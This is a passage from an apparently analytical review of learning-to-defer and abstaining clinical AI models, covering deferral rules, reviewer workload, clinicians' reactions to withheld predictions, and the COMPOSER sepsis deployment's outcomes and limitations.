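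The system has to balance two aims, curing the infection and avoiding broad-spectrum drugs, whose overuse breeds resistance. It scores each antibiotic by:

reward = ω × (1 if the drug works) + (1 − ω) × (1 if it is not broad-spectrum)

Suppose a narrow drug has an 85% chance of working and a broad one 95%. If the reward gives a weight ω of 0.8 to the drug working and the remaining 0.2 to its being narrow, the expected rewards are 0.88 for the narrow drug and 0.76 for the broad one, so the system recommends the narrow drug. It switches to the broad one only when ω exceeds about 0.91. The researchers trained policies with different values of ω and let the system's users choose among them. These policies did better than the clinicians' actual prescriptions on both aims.

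Antibiotic choice is an unusually favourable setting for learning to defer. The laboratory had tested each infection against several antibiotics, so the records show whether the physician's choice and the model's choice should each have worked. Early warning has no equivalent test. When a physician correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate, successful treatment can prevent the deterioration and make the prediction look wrong, and the same can happen to a model's alert. A deferral rule trained on early-warning records would therefore underrate the physicians who are best at intervening.

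If physicians and the model are both reliable on easy patients, deferring those patients takes up physicians' time without improving decisions. Deferral should be reserved for patients on whom physicians most outperform the model, who are not necessarily the ones the model is least confident about.

### Deferral on changing time series

A physician's advantage over a model can change from week to week, for instance when a new kind of patient arrives. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, studied forecasting systems that can pay for an expert's forecast. Their system consults an expert when the expert's expected squared error plus the fee is below the expected error of its own forecast. If H is the expert's forecast and Y the true value, the expert's expected error is:

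E(H − Y)² = (E[H] − E[Y])² + Var(H) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(H, Y)

The last term is large when the expert's forecasts rise and fall with the true outcome, Y. Suppose Y has a variance of 4, and two experts' forecasts also each have a variance of 4. The first expert is right on average, but her forecasts are unrelated to Y, so her expected error is 8. The second is off by 1 on average, but his forecasts have a covariance of 3.5 with Y, so his expected error is only 2. A system that always forecasts the average of Y has an expected error of 4. It should therefore never defer to the first expert, but should defer to the second whenever the penalty for consulting him is below 2.

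This suggests testing whether physicians' risk estimates for patients with flat scores vary with those patients' later outcomes. If they do, the estimates add information that the score lacks, but if they vary at random, deferral adds noise.

The system learns the relationship from an archive of all the experts' past forecasts and updates it with the forecasts it pays for. On three real datasets, it had a lower average cost than eight other methods. On one dataset, the share of forecasts it bought fell from 100% to 0% as the fee rose.

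Montreuil and colleagues assume that a consultation changes what the system observes but not the outcome. That assumption fits weather forecasting, but a physician who sees a worrying patient will often treat them, which can change the outcome. The method would therefore need substantial changes before a hospital could use it for early warning.

### Reviewing 480 deferrals a day

Suppose a hospital uses an early-warning model to score 100 patients every hour and defers 20% of the scores to a physician. That makes 480 deferrals a day out of 2,400 scores, or one deferral every three minutes. If each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 80 hours a day, so more than three physicians would have to be reviewing deferrals at all times.

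The work is still considerable when divided among the existing staff. In the Toronto hospital, a teaching team typically cared for 15 to 25 patients and a nurse for four. A team with 20 patients would receive 96 deferrals a day, and a nurse would receive nearly ten in a 12-hour shift.

The problem gets worse when cases arrive faster than physicians can review them. If 20 cases arrive each hour and one physician spends ten minutes on each, 112 cases are waiting after eight hours. Reviewing them would take almost 19 more hours, and the model has rescored the patients many times in the meantime. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a study of content moderation on online platforms, proposes weighing the benefit of each human review against the delay it causes for other cases in the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise makes the penalty for deferring depend on the current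 state of the system.

Tired reviewers also make more mistakes. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms with a specificity of 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. Their system adjusts its deferrals to the time of day and the expert's recent record. With simulated radiologists reading chest X-rays over a working week, it raised average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 in one group of patients and from 0.774 to 0.806 in another. The researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller. They also warn that hospitals could misuse such records to monitor individual staff.

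In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model how each deferral affects the reviewer's later accuracy. One of their simulated experts starts at 90% accuracy, rises to 100% after a short warm-up and then declines towards 70% as cases accumulate. Their system keeps the number of deferrals between a lower and an upper limit and learns which cases to defer. It was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage. The tests used image datasets, and the simulated experts recovered only between sessions, so the results show that workload can matter, but not how much it does on a ward.

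### Grouping, ranking and quotas

Grouping deferrals by patient saves the most work when risk trajectories are flat. If the same 20 patients have scores in the uncertain range all day, they account for all 480 deferrals, and reviewing each patient once would cut the number of reviews by 96%. If each of the 100 patients instead had an independent 20% chance of deferral every hour, nearly all of them would be deferred at least once a day, leaving nearly 100 reviews.

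A grouped case must be able to reopen, or it will hide later deterioration just as a silenced alert would. Reasonable triggers would be a new laboratory result, a clear change in the score or a review more than 12 hours old. With only the 12-hour trigger, the 20 patients would need 40 reviews a day.

**Ranking.** The queue should put the patients who would benefit most from a review at the top. Using the same penalties and the same imperfect physician as before, but leaving out the cost of the physician's time, the benefits are:

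| Patient's risk | Expected cost of the model's best decision | Expected cost of the physician's errors | Benefit of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 6% | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 9% | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.86 | −0.26 |

Ranking by entropy would put the patient with a 40% risk first, even though that patient should go straight to a work-up. The exact order depends on the penalties and on the assumption that the physician is equally good at every level of risk, which nobody has checked.

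**Quotas.** With time for only two reviews, the physician would see the patients at 9% and 6%. The patient at 20% would get a work-up without a review, and nobody would act on the one at 3% until the next score. Every deferral rule needs defaults like these for cases the physician can't reach. A third review would have been worth 0.32, which is the value of additional physician time on this shift.

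*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a separate limit on how many cases each reviewer gets in each batch, such as one working day's cases, because work balanced over a month can still overload reviewers on particular days. On a ward, even a daily limit may be too coarse, because a quota of 40 reviews could run out by noon and leave none for a patient whose risk becomes uncertain in the afternoon.

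Staffing for the average number of reviews is not enough either. In *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026) estimate the demand for intensive care nurses as the expected number of deteriorating patients plus a margin for chance variation. If 100 patients each have a 20% chance of needing a review in a given hour, the average is 20 reviews and the standard deviation is 4. Their basic formula, with its margin of 1.28 standard deviations, then gives a capacity of 26 reviews. This calculation assumes that patients are independent, which is unlikely if a laboratory delay makes many scores uncertain at once.

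### Who should receive the case

In the Toronto study, the F1 score was 0.38 for residents, 0.37 for attending physicians and 0.27 for nurses. Verma and colleagues caution against reading much into these differences, because they did not design the study to compare the groups. Even if the gap is real, it may be better to contact a nurse first, since a nurse with four patients can reach the bedside sooner than a doctor with 20.

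The best recipient can also depend on what information comes with the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the expert and the extra information together. It picks the combination with the lowest total of expected loss from errors and fees for the expert and the information. Suppose the total is 0.70 for a nurse's review and 0.65 for a physician's. A new lactate result might lower the nurse's total to 0.50 but raise the physician's to 0.70, because the test adds a fee and the physician would have made the right decision without it. The system should then send the case to the nurse and order the test, although the physician is the better choice when no test is available. The researchers tested the method on tasks such as checking factual claims, not on patients.

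On a ward, the reason for the deferral could guide who receives the case. A nurse can replace a missing or outdated measurement. If the score stays near the threshold despite fresh data, the patient needs someone who can examine them and change the treatment, ideally the doctor who already knows them. At night that doctor is usually at home. Verma and colleagues collected predictions only during weekday working hours and suspect that clinicians may be less accurate overnight and at weekends. A deferral rule trained on those predictions could therefore send too many cases to the doctor on call.

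## What clinicians do when the model declines to answer

The case for deferral usually rests on an assumption about the clinician. Researchers collect the model's predictions and the clinicians' decisions separately, then simulate teamwork by using the clinician's recorded decision wherever the model would have abstained. The result is valid only if, for the same patients:

P(clinician is right | clinician knows the model abstained) = P(clinician is right | no model)

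The calculations in the previous section also relied on this. They assumed a physician who recognises 80% of the patients who will deteriorate, which made deferral worthwhile at risks from 3.7% to 24%. If reading a deferral message lowered that 80% to 70%, deferral would be worthwhile only at risks from 4.2% to 18%.

Some studies simulate clinicians' responses using rules. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, one rule had the simulated clinician accept every prediction for patients who were elderly, took several medications, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint, and 20% of predictions for everyone else. The rule draws on research into which alerts clinicians accept, but it can't show how they react when the model makes no prediction.

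### Why hiding predictions is attractive

Seeing a wrong prediction can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

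Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without it, though each group made only 30 such readings.

Training doctors in AI literacy does not seem to be enough to protect them from an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of such training, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

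### Testing the assumption on 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether clinicians who know that a model has abstained decide as if there were no model. They wrote up 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep up with the body's needs. The model scored three possible causes from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning "likely":

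- pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics
- heart failure, which they treat with diuretics to remove fluid
- chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, which they treat with steroids

A patient could have any combination of these, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to determine the true diagnoses.

The 259 clinicians worked in nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine. Each completed nine cases online, rating the likelihood of every diagnosis and choosing treatments. They did the first three cases without the model. For the remaining six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. The deferral group could continue only after confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether the model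 had predicted the condition.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They picked 28 of the 135, about three of which were correct, so that the abstentions would not be perfect. (The main text describes this as hiding every wrong prediction. But the other 107 were only 91% accurate, so about ten wrong ones must have stayed on display.)

These are the results for the 28 selected predictions:

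| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False-positive diagnoses | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy but less of the lost treatment accuracy. Missed treatments still rose from 31% without the model to 42% with deferral, which was statistically significant at the 5% level. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which was not significant, so the evidence that deferral causes missed diagnoses is weaker than the evidence that it causes missed treatments.

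Even the result on treatments should be read with some caution. The researchers preregistered diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome, and missed treatments were one of several other measures. Each figure also comes from a separate statistical model, so the figures do not quite add up. With error rates of 41% and 42%, treatment accuracy should be about 58% or 59%, not 55%.

A larger problem is that everyone did the cases without the model first, so comparing 31% with 42% also compares earlier cases with later ones. If clinicians got tired or treated less readily as the survey went on, missed treatments could have risen without any deferral message. The researchers randomised only the comparison between the two groups who used the model, where the rates were 41% and 42%. A third group that worked without the model for all nine cases would have separated the effect of the message from the effect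 of the order.

The model still seems to have helped overall. On the 107 predictions shown to everyone in the later cases, treatment accuracy was 76% without the model, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the deferral group. Averaged over all 135 predictions, including the 28 selected ones, accuracy was about 73% without the model, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral. A hospital that counts all mistakes equally might therefore reasonably choose deferral. A hospital that worries mainly about untreated patients has less reason to, and Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in acute respiratory failure.

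### Physicians and other practitioners

The sample included 191 physicians and 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose medical training is shorter.

| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy, physicians | 62% | 52% | 54% |
| Treatment accuracy, other practitioners | 66% | 48% | 61% |
| Missed treatments, physicians | 32% | 40% | 43% |
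| Missed treatments, other practitioners | 31% | 43% | 41% |

The nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost more accuracy when they saw wrong predictions, and regained much more of it when the system hid those predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that practitioners who normally work under supervision may be less confident in their own judgement and more willing to agree with an outside opinion. This explanation would fit the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, in which less experienced readers followed the AI more.

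However, missed treatments were 10 or 11 percentage points more common with deferral than without the model in both groups, including the one with longer training. The study was too small to compare the groups formally, and its confidence intervals are wide, so the apparent differences between the groups could be due to chance.

### Possible reasons for the missed treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean the patient did not have the condition. The knowledge check should have prevented this, but a person can answer it correctly and still read a missing score as a "no" soon afterwards.

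The error rates allow a rough test of this idea. Clinicians who read deferral as "no" should make fewer false-positive errors and more misses. In diagnosis, false positives fell by 6 points and misses rose by 7 compared with when clinicians worked alone, which suggests that they became more reluctant to diagnose the condition without getting worse at recognising it. The treatment results don't fit as well, because missed treatments rose by 11 points and needless ones did not fall. Something else may have made treatment decisions worse, or the estimates may be too noisy for this test.

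Availability bias, the tendency to judge something as likelier when it comes to mind easily, is another plausible explanation. A clinician who sees a score of 90 for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia may settle on heart failure and think less about pneumonia. Researchers could test this by comparing deferrals shown next to high scores with deferrals shown next to low ones. The explanation matters for hospitals because a model with only one output shows no competing diagnosis to draw the clinician's attention.

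The researchers also think clinicians may have needed more training in what deferral means. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%. Among the 78 who had, they rose from 35% to 37%. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians and men, and it is unclear which of these differences mattered. If experience is the reason, the problem might fade as staff get used to the system.

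Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average rating was 1.17 without the model, 1.20 with all predictions and 1.27 with deferral. A message that makes a case seem difficult could lead clinicians to assess the patient more carefully or to hesitate to start treatment.

Treatments may have changed more than diagnoses because AI can influence how clinicians manage a patient even when it doesn't change their diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation in which radiology trainees saw wrong AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The opposite mismatch, a wrong classification with the right management, happened in only 4.3% of evaluations. The trainees saw wrong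 estimates rather than abstentions, but the finding suggests that a study of diagnoses alone can miss much of a model's effect on decisions.

### How much of this applies to a ward

The clinicians in this study read case descriptions in an online survey. They knew each patient needed a decision, and they had no other patients waiting. On a ward, the nurse or doctor first has to notice the message, and a wrong decision can harm a real patient. Jabbour and colleagues say pressure to be accurate could change how much clinicians rely on the model.

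The hand-picked abstentions are a bigger departure from practice, because a hospital cannot check the true diagnosis before deciding which predictions to hide. A model that abstains when its confidence is low will also hide many correct predictions, so staff would lose some useful information and accuracy would probably improve less than in the survey. Reactions to the abstention message might carry over better, since the clinicians could not tell whether a hidden prediction was right.

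An early-warning model also normally gives one score per patient, so diagnoses do not compete for attention. However, a nurse often sees a list of several patients with their scores, and a blank entry among high scores might similarly get less attention, although this is a guess.

The survey also tested single decisions, whereas a patient on a ward gets new measurements and scores over time. A nurse who does nothing about a deferral at noon may notice a change at 1 p.m., so staff would catch some missed cases later. For a patient with a flat trajectory, the model would more likely repeat the same deferral message every hour. Staff might learn to ignore it, as they do with repeated alerts, but the survey had only three cases with deferrals, too few to test this.

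### What helped people judge wildlife photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the wording of the message separately from the prediction. They paid 198 people online to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images on which the model had deferred, 20 for each type of message. The researchers chose the images so that the model's hidden prediction was right half the time.

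| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the image | 58.4% |
| A notice that the model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both the notice and the prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from the published averages.)

The notice on its own raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think people took it to mean the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long anyone spent on the images. Across all conditions, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

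Showing the prediction reduced accuracy because people and the model tended to be wrong on the same images. When the model was right, people looking at the image alone already agreed with it 69.6% of the time, so the prediction could correct few of them. When it was wrong, they agreed only 44.9% of the time, so it could mislead more of them. Showing a correct prediction without the deferral notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and showing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People also followed the model more when they were unsure. If the same is true of clinicians, showing them a risk score that would otherwise be withheld would influence them most in the cases where the score is least reliable.

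The photograph study has a fairer comparison than the clinical one because each participant saw all four types of message in random order. Deferral also looks better in the photograph study, for several possible reasons. Participants made one yes-or-no judgement about each image, with no neighbouring predictions, and did not have to decide on a treatment. The main results are also accuracies, which could improve even if a notice led people to miss more animals, provided they reported fewer that were not there.

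Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other data or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the notice, but the effects of the messages combined somewhat differently. The study is decent evidence that the wording of a deferral matters, but its results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a hospital.

### Keeping the uncertain advice on the screen

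A system can display a doubtful prediction with a warning or in a less direct form instead of hiding it. Recent experiments on this have produced conflicting results about whether imperfect advice does harm.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases, each with 14 to 16 possible combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Five specialists had rated every option. Each physician saw one type of AI advice on all but one case, and the researchers deliberately chose cases where the model's advice was often poor.

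| Advice | Physicians' choices rated optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no type of advice made physicians do significantly better or worse than no advice. Many physicians improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a similar treatment, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the drugs. Weak advice may have done less harm here than with the photographs because a treatment plan can be partly right, while an answer of "animal" or "no animal" cannot. A choice between "alert" and "no alert" cannot be partly right either.

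The less direct formats had their own problems. When the model's list of treatments to avoid wrongly included a good one, physicians chose treatments on the list 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without the model. Some physicians who saw several options disliked having to choose between them, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A conformal prediction set containing both "death" and "survival" seems likely to draw the same complaint. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way for a person to use such a set, and that it is still unclear how these sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty.

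In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts judging a model's predictions about blood cell images were still overconfident in its wrong predictions even when they could see its uncertainty. Explaining the uncertainty lowered their confidence in wrong predictions that the model had marked as uncertain, but had mixed effects on wrong predictions made with high confidence. A model that abstains only when its confidence is low also lets these high-confidence errors through.

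Displaying uncertainty can increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of the disease on scans. When uncertainty was displayed, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Higher trust and faster review might be useful for routine checking, but a deferral is supposed to make someone look more closely.

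Nurses may also find the displays hard to use. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses. They gave mixed ratings to plain predictions and negative ratings to simple uncertainty intervals, which they found unclear and of limited clinical value. One nurse thought a calibrated version could help decide whether to order a urine test. Another wanted to see which factors had led to the result.

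Giving reasons can also mislead physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI answer with citations, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI wrongly contradicted a correct answer, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing but wrong citations may have been harder. Still, giving reasons for a doubtful prediction could make physicians more likely to accept it, which explaining why it is doubtful should not do.

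### Wording a deferral message on a ward

None of these experiments tested deferral messages on a ward, so the advice in this section is inference. It is based on the suspicion that some clinicians read a missing prediction as a negative one. A blank space encourages this reading, and so does a bare label such as COMPOSER's "indeterminate". COMPOSER's developers were unsure how staff should respond to that label. The message "The model defers to you" at least tells clinicians that they have to decide, but not why or what to do next.

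For a patient whose data are out of date, a better message might be:

> The model has not produced a risk score since 2 p.m. This does not mean the patient's risk is low. The last blood count is 31 hours old. Please repeat it and assess the patient by 4 p.m.

For a patient whose score has stayed near the threshold despite new measurements, it might be:

> The patient's risk has been near the alert threshold for 12 hours, and new results have not resolved the uncertainty. Please assess the patient by 4 p.m. and record whether you expect deterioration.

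Every message of the first kind should include the words "This is not a low score", because a one-time explanation may not have been enough in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. "This patient is not at low risk" could be wrong, since the estimates for COMPOSER suggest that patients without a score can be at lower risk than average. If a hospital knows how often patients with the same kind of deferral deteriorate, it could include that figure in the message.

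Naming the missing measurement gives staff a way to reduce the uncertainty. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, an interface that displays a patient's future sepsis risk with a range of uncertainty and recommends laboratory tests that could narrow the range. For a patient who is unlike the training data, the message could instead point out what is unusual. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study with sepsis clinicians, found that highlighting unusual features could help them reassess a patient at difficult moments, but the clinicians thought such cues were unlikely to change decisions that guidelines already dictate.

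Both messages prompt staff to assess the patient, not to start treatment. A message that pushed staff towards antibiotics might prevent some missed treatments but also lead to more needless ones.

It is harder to decide whether to show the withheld prediction. The photograph study supports hiding it, but the sepsis treatment study suggests that doctors can sometimes improve on poor advice. A reasonable compromise is to have the clinician record a judgement before seeing the model's estimate. This would protect the clinician's independent opinion and produce the records of physicians' predictions that learning-to-defer algorithms need, although it adds a step for busy staff. It would work less well for a patient near the threshold, because the message itself reveals the approximate score, and staff can usually see the patient's NEWS anyway.

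A hospital could test the wording on written cases before using it with patients. It would randomly assign clinicians to work with no model throughout, with a bare deferral notice, or with the fuller message, and would count missed and needless responses separately. The hospital would need the group without a model to tell whether clinicians were reacting to the message or just getting tired.

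## Whether abstention improves patient outcomes

Written cases can show how clinicians react when a model abstains, but not whether patients do better. The most direct evidence from live care comes from COMPOSER, a sepsis model that withholds its score when a patient's data look too unfamiliar. Deaths from sepsis fell after two emergency departments in San Diego began using it, but it is much harder to tell whether abstention contributed.

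### The COMPOSER deployment

The two departments see about 100,000 patients a year. One belongs to a referral hospital for the most complex cases and the other to an urban safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 adults who met the definition of sepsis within 12 hours of arriving. Of these, 5,065 came in the 705 days before COMPOSER went live on 7 December 2022, and 1,152 came in the 145 days afterwards.

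This was a before-and-after study, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without the early-warning model. They fitted a statistical model to the monthly results from before the launch, adjusting for season, patient numbers, age, severity, other illnesses and COVID-19, and projected it forward.

| Outcome | Before launch | Expected without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
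| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Complete sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Fluids on time, in shock or low blood pressure | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Transfers to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

(The sepsis bundle is a checklist of blood tests, cultures, antibiotics and fluids, each with a time limit.)

Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), which amounts to 22 extra survivors in just under five months. The improvements in the bundle, antibiotics and fluids were also statistically significant, but the small drop in transfers to intensive care was not.

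### How much of the fall the alerts could explain

The estimate depends heavily on the projection. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, and a simple comparison of the two periods gives a confidence interval from a 2.7-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The remaining 1.1 points of the estimated reduction come from the projection that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. A rise is plausible because the launch was in December and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter, but the projection is hard to check with so few months of results after the launch.

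The alerts may also have changed who counted as septic. The definition required a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and both depend on staff suspecting an infection. The departments recorded 7.2 septic patients per day before the launch and 7.9 after it. If the alerts led staff to investigate and treat milder infections, measured mortality would fall without any patient's chances improving. Winter could equally explain the increase. Organ-failure scores and lactate levels were also about the same in both periods, which makes a large effect less likely.

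A rough count of the alerts also makes it doubtful that they account for all 22 extra survivors. At 235 a month, there were about 1,120 alerts in total. If about 20% were correct, as in earlier tests of COMPOSER, that makes about 225 correct alerts. They would have had to save nearly one in ten of the patients concerned, when overall mortality was only about one in ten. If the antibiotic rate covers all septic patients, about 21 more of them than expected got antibiotics on time, and it is unlikely that almost all of these patients survived because of it.

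Several things could explain this. The alerts may have been more accurate in live use, the patients concerned may have been much sicker than average, or antibiotics may have come sooner even for patients who would have met the deadline without an alert. Staff also went through months of preparation, teaching and feedback, which could have improved sepsis care for patients who never triggered an alert. Boussina and colleagues raise the possibility that the launch made staff more aware of sepsis, in which case some of the benefit came from the campaign rather than the model.

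Mortality fell significantly at the safety-net hospital but not at the referral hospital. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the referral hospital may have had other illnesses that limited the benefit of prompt treatment. They add that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew they were being observed, an effect that could fade.

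### What nurses and physicians did with the alerts

An alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart. It showed the main reasons for the score and three possible answers: no infection suspected, treatment or work-up already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". Nurses chose the last answer for about 55% of alerts and closed only 5.9% without answering. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month, so alert fatigue was unlikely.

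Boussina and colleagues think these notifications could explain the lower mortality. Antibiotics came about 20 hours sooner when the nurse planned to notify a physician than when the nurse closed the alert without answering. However, they also came about 19 hours sooner when the nurse answered that treatment or a work-up was already under way, which the alert cannot have started. Even when the nurse suspected no infection, they came 13 hours sooner, a difference just short of statistical significance. The comparison group was small and unusual, so these figures are poor evidence that notifying a physician sped up treatment.

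Physicians saw a more discreet alert, which Gabriel Wardi, one of the developers, described as "a little blue cross" in an interview with Brooks (2024), in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*. In *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues (2024) surveyed nurses, physicians and other practitioners shortly after they had cared for a patient with an alert. Of 114 responses, 38% rated the alert as useful, 39% were neutral and 23% did not find it useful. Among physicians with up to five years' experience, 14% reported that the alert had changed how they managed the patient, compared with none of the more experienced physicians.

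Ramesh and colleagues consider 14% large enough to be a major contributor to the fall in deaths. That seems optimistic, because the figure covers only the less experienced physicians, and about half of the staff invited did not respond. But physicians may not notice every effect of an alert, particularly if a nurse has already taken blood before they arrive.

### What staff saw when COMPOSER abstained

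Clinicians probably saw no message for an indeterminate case. According to Ramesh and colleagues, the mark on the physicians' board, like the nurses' alert, appeared only when the score crossed the alert threshold. None of the published descriptions mentions such a message, although none explicitly rules one out.

Shashikumar and colleagues had cited research in which a message about unusual cases helped people catch a model's mistakes. In the San Diego deployment, though, abstention seems to have removed some alerts before anybody saw them, and nobody was told that the model had deferred. The deployment therefore can't show whether telling clinicians about a deferral would lead to missed treatments like those in the survey of clinicians.

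### Why the study cannot isolate abstention

Boussina and colleagues did not randomise patients, and both departments switched to COMPOSER on the same day, so there was no comparison group from the same months. They acknowledge this and report that no other quality-improvement project was running at the time. A randomised comparison of COMPOSER with no model would have shown whether the whole system saved lives, but not whether abstention contributed, because every patient in the COMPOSER group would have had the version that abstains. Isolating the effect of abstention would require comparing that version with one that scores every patient but is otherwise the same.

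The study also left out patients without sepsis, who may have the most to gain. Abstention was mainly meant to reduce false alarms, which by definition occur in patients without sepsis, so counting deaths among septic patients would miss most of its intended benefit. If 20% of the alerts were right, about 900 of the 1,120 were false. The researchers did not examine whether the patients with false alerts received needless antibiotics, or how much that treatment cost.

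The 9.5% mortality figure could still capture harm from withheld scores, because the researchers identified septic patients from their records rather than from the alerts. It therefore includes anyone who died after COMPOSER withheld a score. But the researchers did not report these patients separately, so the average would not show whether a few died because an alert never came.

Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, provide a formula that helps to clarify how silent abstention could work at all. If an alert changes every patient's risk by the same proportion, then:

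outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × true alerts

Here ρ is the risk with the alert divided by the risk without it. With ρ = 0.8, a model that correctly flags 100 patients who would otherwise deteriorate prevents 20 deteriorations. If the model silently abstains on 8 of those patients and ρ stays the same, it prevents 18.4. Silent abstention can never add a true alert, so it can prevent more deteriorations only if staff respond better to the remaining alerts, which lowers ρ. To match the original 20, staff would have to prevent 21.7% of the flagged deteriorations instead of 20%.

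That is a modest improvement, and fewer false alarms might well achieve it. But nobody measured it in San Diego, and a hospital can't calculate it from old records, because they don't show how clinicians would have responded to the alerts. Schuler and colleagues also point out that the effect may differ between patients. Two models can flag the same number of high-risk patients even if one finds patients whom treatment can help and the other finds patients who are already too ill. If abstention mostly hides early, ambiguous cases of sepsis, losing 8% of the true alerts could reduce the benefit by more than 8%.

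### Outcome studies of models without an abstention step

Models that score every patient have produced results about as good as COMPOSER's, so a fall in deaths after a launch is not a sign that abstention worked. Because the hospitals, patients and staff all differed, the comparison also doesn't show that abstention is useless.

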